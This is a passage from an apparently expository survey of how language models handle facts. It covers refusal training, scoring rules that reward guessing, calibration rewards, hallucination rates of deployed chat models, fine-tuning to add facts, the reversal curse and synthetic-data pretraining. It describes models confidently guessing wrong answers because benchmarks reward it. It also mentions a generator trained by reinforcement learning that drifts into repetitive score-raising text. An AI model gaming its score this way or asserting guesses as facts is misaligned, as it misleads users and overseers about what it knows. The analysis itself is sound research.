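Recall Rewrite both deletes unknown claims and adds 302 refusals. Another of Becker and colleagues' runs, which used the same filter but had only 100 refusals in the training set, helps separate the two effects. The share of supported claims in biographies was 43.9 per cent instead of 56.2, and the model refused 66 times instead of 252. The 43.9 per cent is slightly below the 45.1 per cent that uncertainty filtering achieved with three refusals. The questioning procedure may therefore be no better than token probabilities at cleaning up answers, and most of its lead on biographies seems to come from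 the refusals it adds.

To test for a causal effect, Becker and colleagues built three training sets from the same prompts. Each set had 1,777 answers and the same 302 refusals, and the sets differed only in which factual claims were kept in the answers.

| Factual claims kept in the answers | Refusals, of 500 biographies | Supported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known only | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8 per cent |
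| Half known, half unknown | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5 per cent |
| Unknown only | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1 per cent |

They conclude that a higher share of known claims makes a model more factual. Going from half to all known claims supports that conclusion, but going from none to half made almost no difference to accuracy. On the test with 500 mixed subjects, tuning on the half-known set gave slightly lower accuracy than tuning on the unknown one, at 78.7 against 79.0 per cent. This doesn't seem to match the linear relationship that Gekhman and colleagues fitted to their short questions, in which each unfamiliar fact lowered accuracy slightly.

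The refusal counts suggest why. All three sets contained the same refusals, but the model learned to refuse questions about obscure people only from the set whose answers contained only facts the base model knew. In that set, the examples answered the prompts the base model knew about and declined the rest. In the other two, some examples asserted things the model didn't know while others declined, so its knowledge was a poor guide to which response was wanted. Kang and colleagues' control, which assigned "I don't know" answers at random, had a similar result.

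If this explanation is right, adding refusals to a training set helps little unless the other answers contain almost no unknown claims. However, the evidence comes from only one small model and one set of prompts. The answers in the three sets also differed in length, from an average of 16.5 claims in the known set to 12.6 in the unknown set.

Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, propose a gentler treatment that keeps doubtful claims in the training answers but stops the model from becoming too sure of them. To the usual loss they add a penalty proportional to

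$$-\log\left(1 - p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

at factual tokens in sentences labelled as poorly supported. The penalty grows as the model approaches certainty. It applies only where the target token is already the model's first choice and would remain so after losing some probability, so the model still learns to write the sentence. But the labels describe how well a sentence is supported, which is not the same as whether the base model knows it. The question-answering tests also supplied retrieved passages, so they reveal little about whether the method reduces guessing from memory.

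### When a guess pays

All of these methods change the examples a model imitates. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the way developers grade a model's answers can encourage it to answer even when it doesn't know. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

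Most tests would not have penalised the model for guessing. If a right answer scores 1 while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, a model that is right with probability $p$ can expect $p$ points from answering and none from declining. Even a date picked at random, with $p = 1/365$, scores more on average than declining. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers this way.

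More generally, suppose a right answer earns $a$ points, a wrong one loses $b$, and declining scores $s$. Answering pays when

$$pa - (1-p)b > s, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{s+b}{a+b}.$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = s = 0$, the threshold is zero, so the best policy is always to answer. The formula also explains why Kang and colleagues' model guessed when refusals were penalized as much as errors and declined when refusals carried no penalty. A correct answer scored 2 and an error scored $-3$, so the threshold was $(-3+3)/(2+3) = 0$ in the first case and $3/5$ in the second, well above the one-in-four chance that a blind guess is right.

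Kalai and colleagues propose choosing the threshold first and working out the penalty from it. With $a = 1$ and $s = 0$, a threshold of $t$ requires

$$b = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

A model should then answer only above 50 per cent confidence if it loses 1 point for an error, above 75 per cent if it loses 3, and above 90 per cent if it loses 9. (Their paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75 per cent case, but that gives a threshold of two thirds.) They also want each test question to state the threshold so that a model can adjust its caution, since no single level of caution is best on every test.

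The argument is sound about which policy scores highest, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from benchmarks. A benchmark affects a model's weights only through the developer's decisions, such as which version to release and what to reward. Some guessing also starts before tuning. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model that fits its training text well will produce some falsehoods even if the text contains none. For example, they expect a base model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong if 20 per cent of the birthdays in its training text appear only once. A tuned model can avoid these errors by declining to answer, if its training makes declining worthwhile.

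### Rewarding caution

Reinforcement learning uses the score to update the model's weights, so the scoring rule matters more there than in a benchmark. If only a right answer earns a point, training can discourage refusals but never encourage them. Suppose that seven of eight replies to the Benedict question name a wrong place and one says "I don't know". All eight score zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. If one of the seven had been right, training would have pushed against the refusal just as hard as against the wrong answers.

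With a penalty of 1 point for errors, the seven wrong replies score $-1$ each and the refusal scores 0, so the average is $-0.875$. The refusal has an advantage of $0.875$ and each wrong reply has an advantage of $-0.125$. Without the penalty, this group gave the model nothing to learn from. Training on it now pushes the model firmly towards declining, even though no reply contained the answer. This works only if the model already declines sometimes.

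Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, report that right-or-wrong rewards often make models give more wrong answers on subjects outside the training questions, and make their stated confidence a worse guide to whether they are right. Their remedy asks the model to state a confidence $q$ along with its answer. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

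$$c - (q - c)^2.$$

A model that is right with probability $p$ can expect

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2,$$

which is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. Suppose the model has a one-in-four chance of being right. If it claims certainty, it can expect $-0.5$ points, and if it reports 25 per cent, it can expect about $0.06$. The reward therefore favours the most accurate answer together with an honest estimate of its accuracy. Damani and colleagues found that training with it improved both. It doesn't teach the model to decline, since a guess honestly labelled as a guess never loses points on average. The user, or a program between the model and the user, has to decide how much confidence is enough.

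However, later training can also increase refusals. Becker and colleagues requested the same 500 biographies from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model after each stage of its alignment tuning. It refused 9 times after supervised fine-tuning, 200 times after preference training and 229 times after reinforcement learning. The share of supported claims rose from 30.7 to 45.7 and then 51.8 per cent, and their number rose slightly overall, from 4,638 to 4,860. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used a language model to judge some replies. Such a judge can score an honest refusal above an obvious invention, which a simple comparison with the right answer can't do.

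Recall Rewrite, applied to the same base model, reached 47.3 per cent with 120 refusals and only 3,730 supported claims. Olmo 3's ordinary later stages therefore achieved a better balance on biographies than Recall Rewrite, which was designed for the purpose. On the mixed subjects, 82.7 per cent of Recall Rewrite's claims were supported, compared with 78.5 per cent for the later stages. Nobody has yet tested whether using both would combine their gains.

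### How often deployed models guess

Current chat models differ widely in how they handle questions they can't answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests language models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining scores zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By the formula above, answering is worthwhile when a model is more than 50 per cent confident.

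The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}.$$

The rate is the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer when it could have declined, not the share of all its answers that are false. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4 per cent. The firm gave rates of 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in posts from October and November 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. The two Gemini models ran at high effort and the others at maximum effort, so some of the difference may come from the settings.

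The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Combined with the rate or the accuracy, it gives a rough estimate of how many right and wrong answers a user would see over 100 of these questions.

| Model | Effort | Guessing rate | Net score | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11 per cent | 54 | about 59 | about 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50 per cent | 48 | about 65 | about 17 |
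| Claude Fable 5.1 | Maximum | about 69 per cent | 46 | 68 | about 22 |

Fable 5.1 gets the most questions right but also guesses the most. Carbon gets about nine fewer questions right than Fable but gives less than a quarter as many wrong answers, which puts it first on the net score. Extreme caution also lowers the net score. Argon gives very few wrong answers but is not among the top three, so it must have got fewer than half the questions right.

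A company can change its models' behaviour considerably within a year. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, with only a modest gain in accuracy. Artificial Analysis then removed questions that had become too easy, so the later figure of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show that the behaviour got worse again.

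Google's models changed even more. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a rate of 88 per cent and a net score of 13 for Google's leading model of November 2025, or about 54 right answers and 41 wrong ones per 100 questions. A year later, on the harder version of the test, Gemini 4 Carbon had about 59 right and 5 wrong. The newer model may well know more, but it gave only five more right answers and 36 fewer wrong ones, so most of the drop in wrong answers came from declining to answer.

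## How well does ordinary fine-tuning add facts?

In April 2023, OpenAI was advising customers not to use fine-tuning to teach its models facts. The advice appears in *Question answering using embeddings-based search*, a worked example for programmers. Willison (2023) quoted it that month and credited it to Ted Sanders of OpenAI. Sanders compared fine-tuning to studying for an exam a week away, because the model may later forget details or misremember facts it never read. He compared putting the facts in the prompt to taking the exam with open notes. He thought fine-tuning was better for teaching tasks and styles.

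OpenAI's later advice is much the same. *Optimizing LLM Accuracy* recommends adding information to the prompt when knowledge is missing, outdated or private, and fine-tuning when the tone or format is wrong. *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, suggests starting with 50 examples. It recommends the method for classification, nuanced translation, output in a set format and correcting failures to follow instructions, but does not list teaching facts as a use.

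Customers can't fine-tune OpenAI's newest models. The guide offers only GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and its two smaller versions, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the smallest. OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new training jobs from 6 January 2027. The remaining GPT-4.1 models and their tuned versions shut down on 14 January, so a model tuned on the last possible day will normally run for little more than a week. Microsoft offers fine-tuning of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several open models on its own platform, and recommends it for style, tasks and specialised domains.

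### Kumar Rocker's strikeouts

Many customers have facts that no pretraining set contains, such as staff lists and internal guidelines, and fine-tuning seems the natural way to add them. In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested this by fine-tuning five models through OpenAI's and Google's commercial services. They used 50 questions about news from September 2024, 150 about invented people, 50 about medical guidelines that had changed and 50 about renamed parts of the software library scikit-learn. The models went through the new facts up to 30 times and the changed facts up to 20 times. Wu and colleagues then tested the models on the training questions and on altered versions of them.

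One training question was how many strikeouts the baseball pitcher Kumar Rocker had in his debut for the Texas Rangers. The altered version was how many batters he struck out in his first game for the team, which anyone who knows the first answer can also answer. The altered medical questions described a patient, and the altered software questions required a line of code.

| Per cent correct | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
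|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, training question | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 6 |
| News, reworded | 98 | 66 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| News, date changed | 4 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Invented people, training question | 100 | 99 | 91 | 4 | 5 |
| Invented people, reworded | 89 | 35 | 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Medical guidelines, training question | 96 | 60 | 72 | 16 | 26 |
| Medical guidelines, patient described | 54 | 36 | 30 | 16 | 22 |
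| Renamed software, training question | 100 | 100 | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| Renamed software, writing code | 18 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

OpenAI's models memorised the new facts almost perfectly, but two of the three lost much of that accuracy when the wording changed. GPT-4o learned that the temperature at the first pitch at Dodger Stadium on 8 September 2024 was 103 degrees Fahrenheit, but it answered 93 when the question was reworded. In the reworded news test, Wu and colleagues also replaced the general instructions before each question, so the new instructions may have caused some of the failures.

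The changed-date test kept the original wording but moved the event into the future. A model can't know the temperature at Dodger Stadium on 8 September 2030 and should decline to answer, but the tuned models answered 103 again. Even GPT-4o mini, which answered nearly all of the reworded news questions correctly, passed only 4 per cent of the changed-date questions. It seems to have linked the stadium to the temperature and ignored the year. Many passes through a training set with no refusals may also have taught the models to answer every question, a habit that Kang and colleagues produced in their experiments.

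The overall averages were 37 per cent on reworded questions about new facts and 19 per cent on altered questions about changed facts. Both include the two Gemini models, which hardly learned even the training questions. OpenAI's three models alone averaged about 60 and 25 per cent.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the models could use the facts they had memorised. For example, they taught the models that an invented person called Zihipel weighs 189 pounds, then asked whether Zihipel weighs over 150. GPT-4o mini improved the most on questions like this, from 38 to 45 per cent, which is still below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. On questions comparing two people, the tuned models scored between 29 and 39 per cent, about the same as before training. Llama 3 8B did much better on the two-step news questions in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment. Much of the difference may be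 because that model had learned to reason in steps before answering, while Wu and colleagues trained theirs to give very short answers.

Changed facts gave the worst results. In one example, the function "chi2" was renamed "chi_squared". GPT-4o gave the new name when asked for it, but when writing code it used "chi2_stat", which is neither name. Wu and colleagues suggest that changed facts are harder because the model has to displace the old fact everywhere it occurs. This is plausible, but the software test also switched from answering questions to writing code, and that alone could explain much of the drop.

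Oddly, the smallest of OpenAI's models appears to have done best. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service trains a model, and Wu and colleagues left most settings at their defaults, so the reason could be the model's size or something about how OpenAI tuned it.

### Ten tones and 259 articles

Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, began with a similar contrast between style and facts. They rewrote short chatbot conversations in ten tones, including formal, sarcastic and melancholic, and fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro on one tone at a time. When the tuned models replied to new prompts, another model matched the replies to the correct tone 96.3 per cent of the time.

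To test whether fine-tuning adds facts, they trained the same model on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sporting events from 2024, after its original training data ended. They asked it questions such as what heat index the town of Iba in the Philippines recorded on 28 April 2024. The model answered 11 per cent correctly, even after 40 passes through the articles.

The two tasks differ in almost every respect, so the comparison supports OpenAI's advice less strongly than it appears to. Picking one tone out of ten takes about 3.3 bits of information. Zhao and colleagues drew three to five facts from each article, for a total of at least 777. If each fact took the 13.4 bits estimated earlier for "Hubbard County", together they would take more than 10,000 bits. The tone test also resembled its training data, while the fact test used questions on a model fine-tuned only on articles.

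They therefore varied these differences one at a time, training nearly 700 models and giving each six tests, for a total of about 4,000 experiments. The facts were about obscure real subjects, invented subjects, and characters for the model to play. To make sure the model couldn't already know a fact, they wrote two incompatible versions of it and chose one at random. For example, an invented football referee called Gotthard Dietrich issued either 317 or 305 yellow cards in his career. They kept only test questions that a model answered correctly every time when its prompt contained the relevant information, so a wrong answer after tuning can't be explained by the question being too hard.

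Accuracy fell sharply, roughly as a power law, as the number of facts rose from 20 to 200 and then 4,000, even though the amount of training text rose in proportion. Only one model was trained on each of the larger sets, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. The same effect would make fine-tuning much less accurate for a customer with a 4,000-item catalogue than for one with a short list of opening hours.

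Numbers were harder to teach than categorical facts, such as which fossils occur together. The tuned models nearly always gave a number of about the right size, but often the wrong one. One model, for example, answered that a campaign had 912 donors when it had 578. Zhao and colleagues found no convincing explanation for this. Half the facts about each invented person in FineTuneBench were also numbers (weight, height and age), which may have lowered those scores.

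The format of the training text had a larger effect. The model learned more from question-and-answer pairs than from encyclopaedia articles with the same number of facts and amount of text. This held even when the test was to fill in a blank in an article, a task that training on articles should prepare a model for. Zhao and colleagues favour the explanation that a model trained on a long article learns to produce a fact only after the text that led up to it, which a direct question doesn't supply. Pretraining somehow still teaches facts from articles, though it uses far more articles and many more wordings of each fact.

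The models also struggled to reason with facts learned through fine-tuning. One invented fact was that a diplomat called Brenton Browder met 107 Australian members of parliament during his time as High Commissioner. The related test question was how many meetings a High Commissioner might realistically aim for, with no mention of Browder. The models did poorly on such questions even when they could state the fact if asked directly. Training on worked examples of reasoning with the facts helped, but made the models worse at direct questions. The comparison with prompting is slightly unfair on these questions, because including information about Browder in the prompt also shows the model which fact to use.

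Under the best conditions, with 20 facts and question-and-answer training, some scores were above 90 per cent. The models came from the same Gemini 1.5 family that scored almost zero in FineTuneBench, so that failure can't reflect a limit on what Gemini could learn. Zhao and colleagues used about 777 question-and-answer pairs and went through them 100 times, so the models were trained on each fact an average of nearly 3,900 times. In FineTuneBench, Wu and colleagues trained them on each fact at most 30 times, always in the same wording.

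### Is a style a kind of fact?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that teaching a model a style does not differ in kind from teaching it a fact. They describe a series of small steps in which a model can learn to write British English, then to write as a British person would, then to play an athlete competing for England at the World Cup, and then to act as if England had won it. The last step is hardly different from learning that England won, and it is difficult to say where in the series style ends and knowledge begins.

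If style were easier to teach because it concerns the model itself, then facts about a character the model plays should be easier to teach than facts about the outside world. In the experiments, one such character was Leif, a park ranger who knows over 750 miles of trails in Yosemite. When the number and type of facts were the same, the models did not learn about Leif significantly more easily than about a real plant or an invented referee. This is evidence against that explanation, and so is the loss function, which treats a sarcastic word and a county name alike.

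The old advice still holds in most practical cases because a style involves so little information. A training set of 600 sarcastic replies repeats the same lesson 600 times, whereas a model has to learn unrelated facts one at a time. Zhao and colleagues also tested only the facts they taught, not whether the model had become worse at facts it already knew. Kaplan and colleagues found such a decline when they taught a model about Bergadena, which is another reason to treat teaching style and teaching facts differently in practice.

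A model's own name and maker are a good test of the argument, because developers routinely teach them in alignment tuning. Pretraining text may mention Claude or ChatGPT many times, but a base model can't learn from it that it is about to become one of them. This is a fact about the world like any other, and the developer has to add it. It also has all the features that made facts easy to teach in Zhao and colleagues' experiments: there are only two or three things to learn, none of them is a number, users ask about them directly, and a developer can easily write a hundred versions of "Who made you?" with the right answer.

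Alignment tuning routinely teaches models new facts, but only a handful of them and with many training examples. This fits the view that the difference between style and facts is one of quantity. However, a chatbot correctly giving its name on a website doesn't prove that its weights contain the name, because companies can also put it in hidden instructions at the start of each conversation. Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether tuning can change who a model says made it. They left out characters with a different maker because Gemini's safeguards override attempts to change what it says about its creator. A fair experiment would teach a model an invented maker for itself and an invented founder for an unrelated company, with the same number of examples of each, and compare the results.

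### From the film to its director

Training a model to answer who made it may also do nothing to help it answer which models a company has made. Berglund and colleagues first described this kind of failure in 2023 and called it the reversal curse. A model that learns "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B and asks for A. They used invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of a film called "A Journey Through Time". After training on sentences that name Barrington before the film, a model can say what she directed but not who directed the film.

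The cause lies in what next-token training rewards. In a sentence that begins with Barrington's name, the loss makes the film's title more probable after the name, but never the name more probable after the title. The associative memory that explained how new facts damage old ones shows the problem more exactly. Training on this sentence adds

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_{\text{film}} - \bar{u})\,k_{\text{Barrington}}^{\top}$$

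to the memory, where $k$ stands for the subject of a question and $u$ for an answer. The reverse question has the film as its subject and Barrington as its answer, so the score for the right answer changes by

$$\eta\,\langle u_{\text{Barrington}},\; u_{\text{film}} - \bar{u}\rangle \times \langle k_{\text{Barrington}},\, k_{\text{film}}\rangle.$$

If the name and the title have nothing in common, both factors are close to zero, so Barrington gains no advantage over any other director. Answering the reverse question would require a second entry in the memory, $u_{\text{Barrington}}\,k_{\text{film}}^{\top}$, which the training does not create.

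Newer models have the same problem. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, repeated the test on Google's Gemma 3 4B. They trained it on many facts in both directions, so that it could learn that the relation can be reversed, and on others in one direction only. It scored close to 0 per cent on the reverse questions about that second group. They then preceded each sentence with a copy that had some words hidden, so that the model had to work out the hidden words from the rest. This raised the score on the celebrities to 45 per cent, but the score fell back to zero when they never hid the celebrity's name.

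These results suggest that the model needs to be trained to produce the name after seeing the title. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of a fact and its reverse, and found them no closer together than those of unrelated facts. Even when training succeeded, the model had apparently stored the fact twice, once in each direction.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, partly overcame the reversal curse without using any reversed examples. They taught Llama 3.2 1B the names of 100 husbands, each paired at random with a wife. The model learned all of them but scored about 0 per cent when asked for the wives. They then added statements that seem to contain no information, such as that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice and that the name of Bob is Bob, and the score rose to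 nearly 50 per cent. But replacing the first kind of statement with "The name of Alice is Alice" gave no improvement, and the score fell to 10 per cent when the names were three tokens long.

A model can sometimes avoid the problem by taking another route to the answer. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) found that fine-tuned models could sometimes reverse a fact that belonged to a larger structure of related facts. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Gemini 2.5 Flash to search its stored facts before answering. After this training, the model could combine facts learned in separate sentences about as reliably as when all the facts were in its prompt. For example, it could conclude that dogs are warm-blooded from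 the facts that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded. The skill carried over to a second set of fine-tuned facts that it had not practised reasoning about. Zhao and colleagues' models might therefore have reasoned better with their new facts if they had been trained to search for them first.

Pure reversals remained difficult. The model had no other way to find the name, so it suggested names one at a time and tried to recall whether each person's description matched. This worked much better than chance, but the model often made mistakes when checking, and it scored much lower than when the facts were in its prompt.

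The problem is much milder for facts that a model learns in pretraining. The strongest models tested by Calderon and colleagues usually answered both direct and reversed questions correctly for well over half of the Wikipedia facts, even without reasoning first. This is probably because the web mentions many of those facts in both orders. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), training on both orders made accuracy nearly the same in each direction, which supports this explanation. Someone writing a fine-tuning set by hand can also include both orders, by adding a question about who directed the film for every question about what Barrington directed.

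## What does it take to put a new fact into the weights?

Writing a fact in both orders helps because a model learns from a sentence only what it has to predict in that sentence. The same is true of whole documents. In a 2023 experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models that could recite 100,000 biographies almost perfectly but failed simple questions about the people in them.

### Where does Anya Briar Forger work?

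Allen-Zhu and Li invented the people and gave each one a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a place of work. A program wrote six sentences about each person, choosing the wording of each from about 50 templates. Anya Briar Forger's biography starts with her birth on 2 October 1996 in Princeton, then covers her time at MIT, her study of communications and her job at Meta in Menlo Park.

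They trained a model of 124 million weights from scratch on one biography per person, for 540 passes through the set. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as which company a person worked for, and tested it on the other half. It answered 9.7 per cent correctly. It did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the name, getting 33 per cent right. A model five times the size, trained for 1,350 passes, also failed.

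Varying the biographies solved the problem.

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7 per cent |
| Five, reworded but in the same order | 41 per cent |
| Five, in the same words but in different orders | 70 per cent |
| Five, reworded and reordered | 96.6 per cent |

With a single biography, Anya's employer always comes after four other facts about her (her birth date, Princeton, MIT and communications). Training therefore raises the probability of "Meta" after her name and all four facts, but a question supplies only her name. Allen-Zhu and Li confirmed this by using a probe to read the employer from the model's internal activations at different points in the biography. In the model trained on one biography per person, the probe was right about 2 per cent of the time until just before the employer's name. With five varied biographies per person,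 it was right nearly every time, even before the text had stated any of the six facts.

Reordering helps because it sometimes puts the employer first. With five random orders, the employer comes first at least once for $1-(5/6)^5$, or about 60 per cent, of the people. The score of 96.6 per cent is well above that, so the model had probably also learned to attach facts to names in general. Varying the biographies of only some people also improved the model's answers about the rest, which supports this explanation.

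In the earlier experiments on recall, tuning could bring out stored facts because varied web text had already linked them to the names in the questions. Here, tuning had no such link to strengthen. Allen-Zhu and Li found that the timing of the questions also mattered. When they mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, the model answered 86.6 per cent of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. In that run, questions outnumbered biographies four to one, which is far from how anyone trains a real model.

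### From 1.3 million tokens to 455 million

The web states facts about famous people in many different ways, but a company manual or a specialist book may state each fact only once. Allen-Zhu and Li recommended having a helper model rewrite such text before training, and noted that the helper doesn't need to know the facts already. In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) developed this idea into a method called EntiGraph. They tested it on 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens, with 4,609 multiple-choice questions.

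EntiGraph begins by asking a language model, in this case GPT-4 Turbo, to list the people, places, concepts and other entities in an article. For an article on American dentistry, the list might include dentists, tooth decay and cosmetic dentistry. The program then picks two or three entities, gives GPT-4 Turbo the whole article again, and asks how those entities relate to each other in it. It repeats this for other pairs and triples, and each reply becomes a training document. An article with $n$ entities has

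$$\binom{n}{2} + \binom{n}{3}$$

pairs and triples, so 22 entities give $231 + 1{,}540 = 1{,}771$ possible documents. This is how a short article can produce so much text without the generator having to think of new angles.

The full set came to 455 million tokens, or about 350 for each of the 1.3 million source tokens. An average article of about 4,900 tokens became 1.7 million, the length of a dozen or more novels. Yang and colleagues then continued pretraining the base model Llama 3 8B for two passes over this text, mixed with ordinary pretraining text to limit forgetting.

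Without the articles in front of it, the model's accuracy rose from 39.49 to 56.22 per cent. The original model scored 60.35 per cent when a search system put relevant passages in its prompt. Training therefore achieved

$$\frac{56.22 - 39.49}{60.35 - 39.49} = \frac{16.73}{20.86} \approx 80 \text{ per cent}$$

of the gain from having the documents at hand. This is a large share of a modest gain. Guessing among four options gives 25 per cent, and GPT-4 reached 86 per cent when it had the relevant article, so much of what the articles contain was beyond an 8-billion-weight model either way. Using both methods together gave 62.60 per cent.

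Training on the original articles alone made the model worse. Paraphrases of the articles helped, but their benefit grew much more slowly with the amount of text than EntiGraph's did, and Yang and colleagues stopped generating them at 38 million tokens. Each doubling of the EntiGraph text added roughly the same number of points, up to 455 million tokens.

It may seem odd that text with no new information can teach a model more than its source. Yang and colleagues explain it by treating the source as a network of relations. If one sentence links A to B and another links B to C, a model trained on the source may learn both links but not the one from A to C, which EntiGraph writes out. In their simplified mathematical account, accuracy after $t$ generated documents is roughly

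$$p + C\left(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\right).$$

Here $p$ is the share of relations that the source states and $C$ is the share that it only implies. The implied relations fall into groups, with $\mu(k)$ the fraction in group $k$ and $a_k$ the chance that a generated document spells out a given relation from that group. If this chance is 1 in 1,000, 1,000 documents cover 63 per cent of the group, and another 1,000 add only 23 points. Relations that are more likely to be spelled out appear early and the rest appear slowly, which fits the measured curve well. The formula also sets a limit, because rewriting can't supply a fact that the source doesn't state or imply.

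After ordinary instruction tuning, the model could also use the new knowledge outside multiple-choice tests. It could discuss changes in American dentistry in response to a question that didn't name the article or its author. It could also compare two articles by the same writer, although each generated document had covered only one article.

Yang's doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), addresses the objection that the model may have learned from GPT-4's abilities and not from the articles. It describes a repeat of the experiment with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the generator, and concludes that the objection is not a significant concern.

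### Seven prompts and 312.7 million facts

A later study, *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), answers the objection more directly, because the model wrote its own training text. It replaced EntiGraph's lists of entities with seven fixed instructions. The instructions were to produce a passage's key concepts, its implications, a mind map, difficult questions with answers, a case study, a discussion between two readers and a teacher's explanation. Qwen2.5-7B applied them repeatedly to 200 Wikipedia passages until it had written 120 million tokens, about 4,000 times the length of the passages. The researchers then trained the same model on this text.

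Its accuracy on 974 questions about the passages rose from 31.31 to 91.27 per cent. The original model scored 91.38 per cent with the passages in its prompt, so training closed nearly all of the gap. These questions ask for short facts stated in a paragraph-length passage, which makes them much easier than EntiGraph's questions about whole articles. On EntiGraph's questions, Tang and colleagues reached 57.03 per cent, less than a percentage point above EntiGraph, but their generator costs about a fiftieth as much to run.

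Plain rephrasing reached 86.86 per cent on the Wikipedia questions, so a model can learn most simple facts from a large number of paraphrases, without more varied text. SEAL, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train the generator, did better than the seven instructions when there was little text but reached only 74.23 per cent at 120 million tokens. The generator had learned to keep producing the kind of text that raised its score, and Tang and colleagues found that its documents had become repetitive.

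A generator given a whole passage may also omit many of its facts. Given a page with a table of prizewinners, for example, it may write about the prize and leave out most of the winners. In *AFCS*, a study from the Chinese technology company Tencent, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) choose the facts before generating any text. Their program goes through an article's sentences, lists and tables to extract "atomic facts", the smallest statements that a particular piece of the source supports. A language model checks each fact against that piece. It then writes summaries, paraphrases, continuations and questions, each built around a chosen fact.

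The program extracted 312.7 million facts from about 6.7 million Wikipedia articles, nearly two thirds of them from tables, lists and numerical entries rather than prose. In articles with at least 100 facts, the generated text covered 82.5 per cent of the facts, compared with 61.2 and 66.5 per cent for two established methods that start from passages. Wang and colleagues then trained base models on 20 billion tokens from each method. The table shows closed-book accuracy in per cent.

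| Training text | PopQA, Olmo 3 7B | SimpleQA, Olmo 3 7B | PopQA, 32B model | SimpleQA, 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 23.06 | 3.63 | 29.17 | 5.94 |
| Best passage-based method | 26.42 | 3.99 | 33.01 | 7.10 |
| Built around chosen facts | 29.80 | 5.63 | 37.22 | 9.11 |

Choosing the facts roughly doubled the improvement on PopQA, but the SimpleQA scores are still very low. The reason may be that each fact got so little text. Twenty billion tokens spread over 312.7 million facts is about 64 tokens per fact, or two or three sentences. Tang and colleagues used about 123,000 tokens for every question in their test, although their passages also contained facts that the test didn't cover. On a fixed budget, the more facts a developer tries to teach, the less thoroughly they can teach each one.

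Working at this scale also produces many errors. Wang and colleagues checked 500 articles by hand and found that 94.1 per cent of the extracted facts were correct. At that rate, the full collection would contain about 18 million errors, which the generator could repeat in several formats.

### Editing the weights directly

All of this is a roundabout way to store a statement that fits on one line. Direct weight editing tries to write the statement into the network without any training documents. It treats one of the model's weight matrices as an associative memory, like the one that explained how learning about Bergadena can damage a fact about Milan. Let $k$ be the model's internal representation of a subject, scaled to length 1, and let $v$ be the output that would make the model give the new answer. In the simplest version, the edit is

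$$\Delta W = (v - Wk)\,k^{\top}.$$

The edited matrix then satisfies $(W + \Delta W)k = v$. Newer methods such as AlphaEdit add a constraint meant to leave other facts unchanged.

Suppose an editor changes the usual temperature for baking a cake from 350 to 450 degrees Fahrenheit. The edit takes effect when the model's internal state resembles $k$, as it would for a question worded like the edited statement. A question about burns in commercial kitchens produces a different state, so the edit may not affect the answer. The method also needs a compact subject and answer. A statement such as "the vote passed by a surprisingly narrow margin" is hard to put in that form, and without the surrounding context it doesn't specify which vote.

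### Forty thousand documents about one fact

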